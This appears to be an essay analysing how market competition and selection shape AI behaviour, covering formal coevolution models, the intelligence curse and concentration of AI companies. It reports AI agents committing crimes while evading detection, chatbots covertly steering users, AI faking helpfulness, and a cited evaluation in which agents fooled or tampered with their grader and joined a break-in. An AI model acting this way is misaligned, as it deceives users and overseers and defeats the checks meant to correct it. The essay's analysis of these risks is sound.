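Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit some profitable crimes. If it earns more, other companies will give their agents the same instruction.

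The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the first two steps but disputes the third. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but most breeds are friendly because breeders chose friendly dogs. Similarly, companies and customers get rid of chatbots that behave badly. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry adds that flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers insist on safety.

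One of Hendrycks's own examples supports this reply. Users abandoned the Internet Explorer browser because it was slow and insecure, and Chrome spread because it worked better.

But customers can only select against faults they notice. Airline passengers notice crashes, whereas most people in the book-buying experiment did not notice that a chatbot was steering them. Customers also have less reason to select against harm to other people. Boudry points out that even a hostile government would not want killer robots that turn on their makers. Obedient robots would still be dangerous to their targets, though. Similarly, a business might want a negotiating agent that is honest with its owner and dishonest with everyone else. Domestication makes AI serve whoever selects it, which may not be the public.

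The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar line in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They worry that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders of crops and animals selected traits that did not affect their control over reproduction, but AI companies select for cognitive ability, which could weaken that control.

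Boudry agrees that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human control could be very dangerous, but says in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. So the main disagreement is about whether market competition would lead companies to give up that control.

### A model of AI and people evolving together

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

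In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share the same trained parameters and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources helping people or spends everything on making more copies. They call the helpful copies aligned. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure, such as a flaw in the shared software, affects the whole lineage at once with probability p. People then restore each helpful copy with probability s and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.

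Helping people therefore works like insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but makes recovery from a failure more likely. If the lineage can't restore itself and people offer no other reward, selection favours this mix:

share of copies that help = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means that no copies help, and a result above 1 means that all of them do. The first term is the value of the insurance, and the second subtracts for unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the results are:

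| Accuracy of people's judgement (s) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85.5% or lower | 0% |

Even when people judge perfectly, only a fifth of the copies in a lineage help. That share falls as the lineage gets better at restoring itself. Once its own capacity reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, selection favours no helping at all, however well people judge.

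Commercial AI differs from this case because customers also pay for help when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose people give copies they judge helpful an extra reward, worth a fraction B of a copy's normal resources. Selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps, provided that:

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If helping costs 10% and the reward is 20%, customers need to judge correctly whether an AI is helpful at least 75% of the time. Paying customers can therefore sustain helpful AI, but only if they can recognise it.

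Good judgement may itself be scarce. Testing AI systems takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit equally, each person does better by leaving the work to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, careful judges then die out. Consumer groups or public testing bodies could do the testing instead, but the model leaves them out.

Harsh punishment does not reliably favor honest systems. In one of the paper's examples, people misjudge 10% of systems and cut the growth of those they consider selfish. Honest helpfulness wins only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. Selfishness does better below that range, and faking helpfulness does better above it, because people sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch the fakes.

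Something like this has already happened in testing. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of about 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Nobody has measured the model's parameters, and Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model also omits the companies that decide which AI systems to copy. It does show that competition alone does not establish Hendrycks's conclusion, because the outcome also depends on how well people judge AI systems and how much those systems need people.

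### If institutions no longer need workers

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. Its argument is about the people who control AI:

1. Governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work brings in taxes and profits.
2. AI will become able to do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply.
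3. Governments and companies will then get their income from AI, and will gain little by educating or employing people.
4. Unless something else forces them to, they will stop investing in people.

Oil states offer some support for the third and fourth steps. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* names Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela among the oil-dependent countries that are much less democratic than similar countries without oil. But *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes an apparent consensus that hides deep disagreement among scholars, including about what the political resource curse is.

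Norway is one large exception. It was already a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it used the income well. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) found that resources raise national income where institutions favour producers and lower it where institutions reward people for grabbing wealth. A reader of the essay series objected that Norway differs from a country such as Congo in too many other ways to prove that institutions made the difference.

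The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two autocracies that are more alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they think staying in power depends on it.

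Autocrats who don't need their people's labour may still need their consent, and voters in a democracy have more say than people under an autocrat. People who fear an intelligence curse reply that AI could also replace soldiers and police, which oil never did. If so, the laws and voting rights that people secure beforehand would matter a great deal, as early rules did for the Web.

AI also differs from oil as a source of income. Oil left in the ground keeps much of its value, but an AI model loses value as soon as a rival releases a better one, so its owner can't keep earning from it without further work.

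One proposed warning sign of the curse is a government that relies on taxing companies instead of workers. This sign had not appeared in 2022, when corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States.

If wages did disappear, commercial selection would get worse even if companies behaved as they do now. Suppose two medicines for different diseases would each help 1,000 people equally, but the people who need the first can pay $500 each and those who need the second can pay only $5 each. The first could earn $500,000 and the second $5,000. A company that chooses products by revenue would ignore people without incomes, however much they needed its products.

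### Whether money will matter more

A related argument is that AI will make existing wealth more powerful. Talent is currently difficult to buy, because the best people are rare, hard to identify and often committed to their own projects. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of a brilliant AI engineer, talented people without money would lose their main advantage.

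This would make it harder for newcomers to develop what established companies have passed over, because they usually begin with more talent than capital.

The argument depends on what remains scarce. If every investor can hire the same AI engineer, none gets an advantage from it, and the gains go to whoever owns the chips, energy and land that the engineer needs. If those also became cheap, someone with a small budget could do what now takes a large company. The argument also assumes that governments won't redistribute much of the wealth. That assumption has some historical support, since large reductions in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues.

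### A few dominant companies or a cheap commodity

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how AI companies could come to control much of the world economy. AI is useful for almost every kind of mental work, companies can supply it worldwide from a few places, and governments consider it vital to national security. If the best systems also stay expensive and secret, competing governments may exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could use that advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics. Eventually they could punish a country or a business by cutting off its access.

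Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. It would require the leading companies to have lasting protection from competitors, and so far they have had little. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and open-weight models trail the best models by only months.

The opposing argument is that AI will become a commodity, like electricity or wheat. If several companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily, competition pushes prices towards marginal cost and most of the value goes to users. The fall in AI prices fits this argument well.

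AI companies have to recover the cost of training, so competition strong enough to make AI a commodity can drive out competitors until only one or two remain, unless investors or governments cover the losses. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to train and has six months before cheap copies appear. If customers would spend $12 billion above running costs in that time, one company could make a profit. Three companies splitting the sales evenly would each get $4 billion and lose $6 billion.

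AI that costs almost nothing could also shift profits to companies that control chips, customer data or access to shoppers, much as the open Web shifted profits to platforms such as Amazon.

Cheap AI would not stop the intelligence curse either. Carvalho notes that two of his other concerns do not depend on protection from competition. One is that elites who no longer need workers will dismantle democratic institutions. The other is that people will stop learning skills that AI has made unprofitable. Cheap AI would reduce extraction by AI companies, but it could replace workers faster.

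### When development becomes cheap

AI can also make neglected projects worth developing. Take a project with a social value (V) of 100, of which its maker can collect 2% (s):

| Development cost (C) | Revenue (sV) | Profit (sV − C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | −3 | Not built |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Built |

If a company collects 2% of a project's value, a project that costs 5 must be worth more than 250 for the company to profit, but one that costs 1 need only be worth more than 50. If the cost falls far enough, someone may do the work for fun and give the result away, and then it no longer matters how much of the value a company could collect.

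This seems most likely in software. A hobbyist could use AI to rebuild the source code of an old commercial game from the compiled program, which might otherwise be too much work for one volunteer.

Copying becomes cheaper too, which reduces what the original makers can collect. Suppose a program worth 100 costs 5 to develop and its maker can collect 20% of that value, for a profit of 15. If AI cuts the cost to 1 but clones reduce the maker's share to 0.5%, revenue is 0.5 and no company will build it. More commercial software will appear only if development costs fall faster than makers' revenue. Lower costs also help people who make scams and habit-forming apps.

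Some costs will fall much less than others. Rebuilding a game suits AI because a computer can check the result against the original, but a new drug still needs slow trials on patients. If discovery accounts for 20% of a drug's cost and testing for 80%, cutting the cost of discovery by 90% lowers the total by only 18%. Training the most advanced AI also remains expensive, so a few companies will still decide how those systems behave.

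### Where seeds and medicines are poor guides

AI models, like seed, are easy to copy, but most customers rent access instead of owning a copy. This means an AI company can change its model overnight, for better or worse, and customers may not notice, whereas a seed company can't change a variety after a farmer has planted it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because users can keep the version they have.

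Unlike hybrid corn seed, AI can also help buyers deal with sellers, including by pointing out when a competitor's product is better value. A capable AI agent could read contracts, compare prices and move its user's data to a cheaper service, which would reduce lock-in. In the flight experiment, a simple request from the user nearly eliminated recommendations of sponsored flights.

But sellers will have agents too, and the buyer's agent may come from a company that takes money from sellers. A buyer's agent protects its user best if the user chooses it, pays for it and can replace it.

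The most important difference is that AI companies can train values into their products. Unlike a light bulb designed to burn out early, an AI system can refuse to deceive a customer. Buyers have good reason to pay for an assistant that won't lie to them, but less reason to pay for one that won't lie to others on their behalf, so the second kind of refusal may need support from the law to survive commercially.

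In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) doubt that good values can survive in the present economy. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too, and they propose limiting resource use and treating AI as a commons. But the flight and book experiments suggested that commercial pressure acts mainly through what companies choose to train and instruct their models to do, so AI does not automatically adopt the goals of the economy around it.

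### Paying providers by how much users benefit

If companies neglect useful projects because they can't collect enough of the value, one remedy is to pay AI providers according to how much their users benefit. Providers would then collect the same share of the value from every project. The original two projects each cost 5, with A worth 100 and B worth 40. If a fund paid every provider 20% of the benefit, A would earn 20 and B would earn 8, so the company would build A.

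The benefit is hard to measure. If the company could inflate B's measured benefit to 120, perhaps by flattering users before they filled in a survey, B would earn 24 and the company would build it after all. Larger payments would also give companies more reason to inflate the measurement.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies already lose track of what users want. A user's desire for meaningful connection is reduced to engagement in the software, then to daily users for the company, and finally to quarterly revenue for investors. People's choices are also a poor measure of benefit, because they mix lasting values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. The Facebook users who had to be paid to leave, for example, were slightly happier afterwards.

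Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. With these, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than living as long as possible. They also suggest AI intermediaries that would help markets respond to such values. But they acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, and someone would have to decide which desires count as real values.

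Paying for results is easier when outsiders can check them. A school system could give an AI tutor to a random half of its students and pay the provider according to how much better those students did than the rest on an exam a year later. The provider would still have a reason to teach only what the exam covered. It is hard to say what the equivalent exam would be for a companion chatbot. The donors who paid for pneumococcal vaccines could count doses, because trials had already shown that the vaccine worked.
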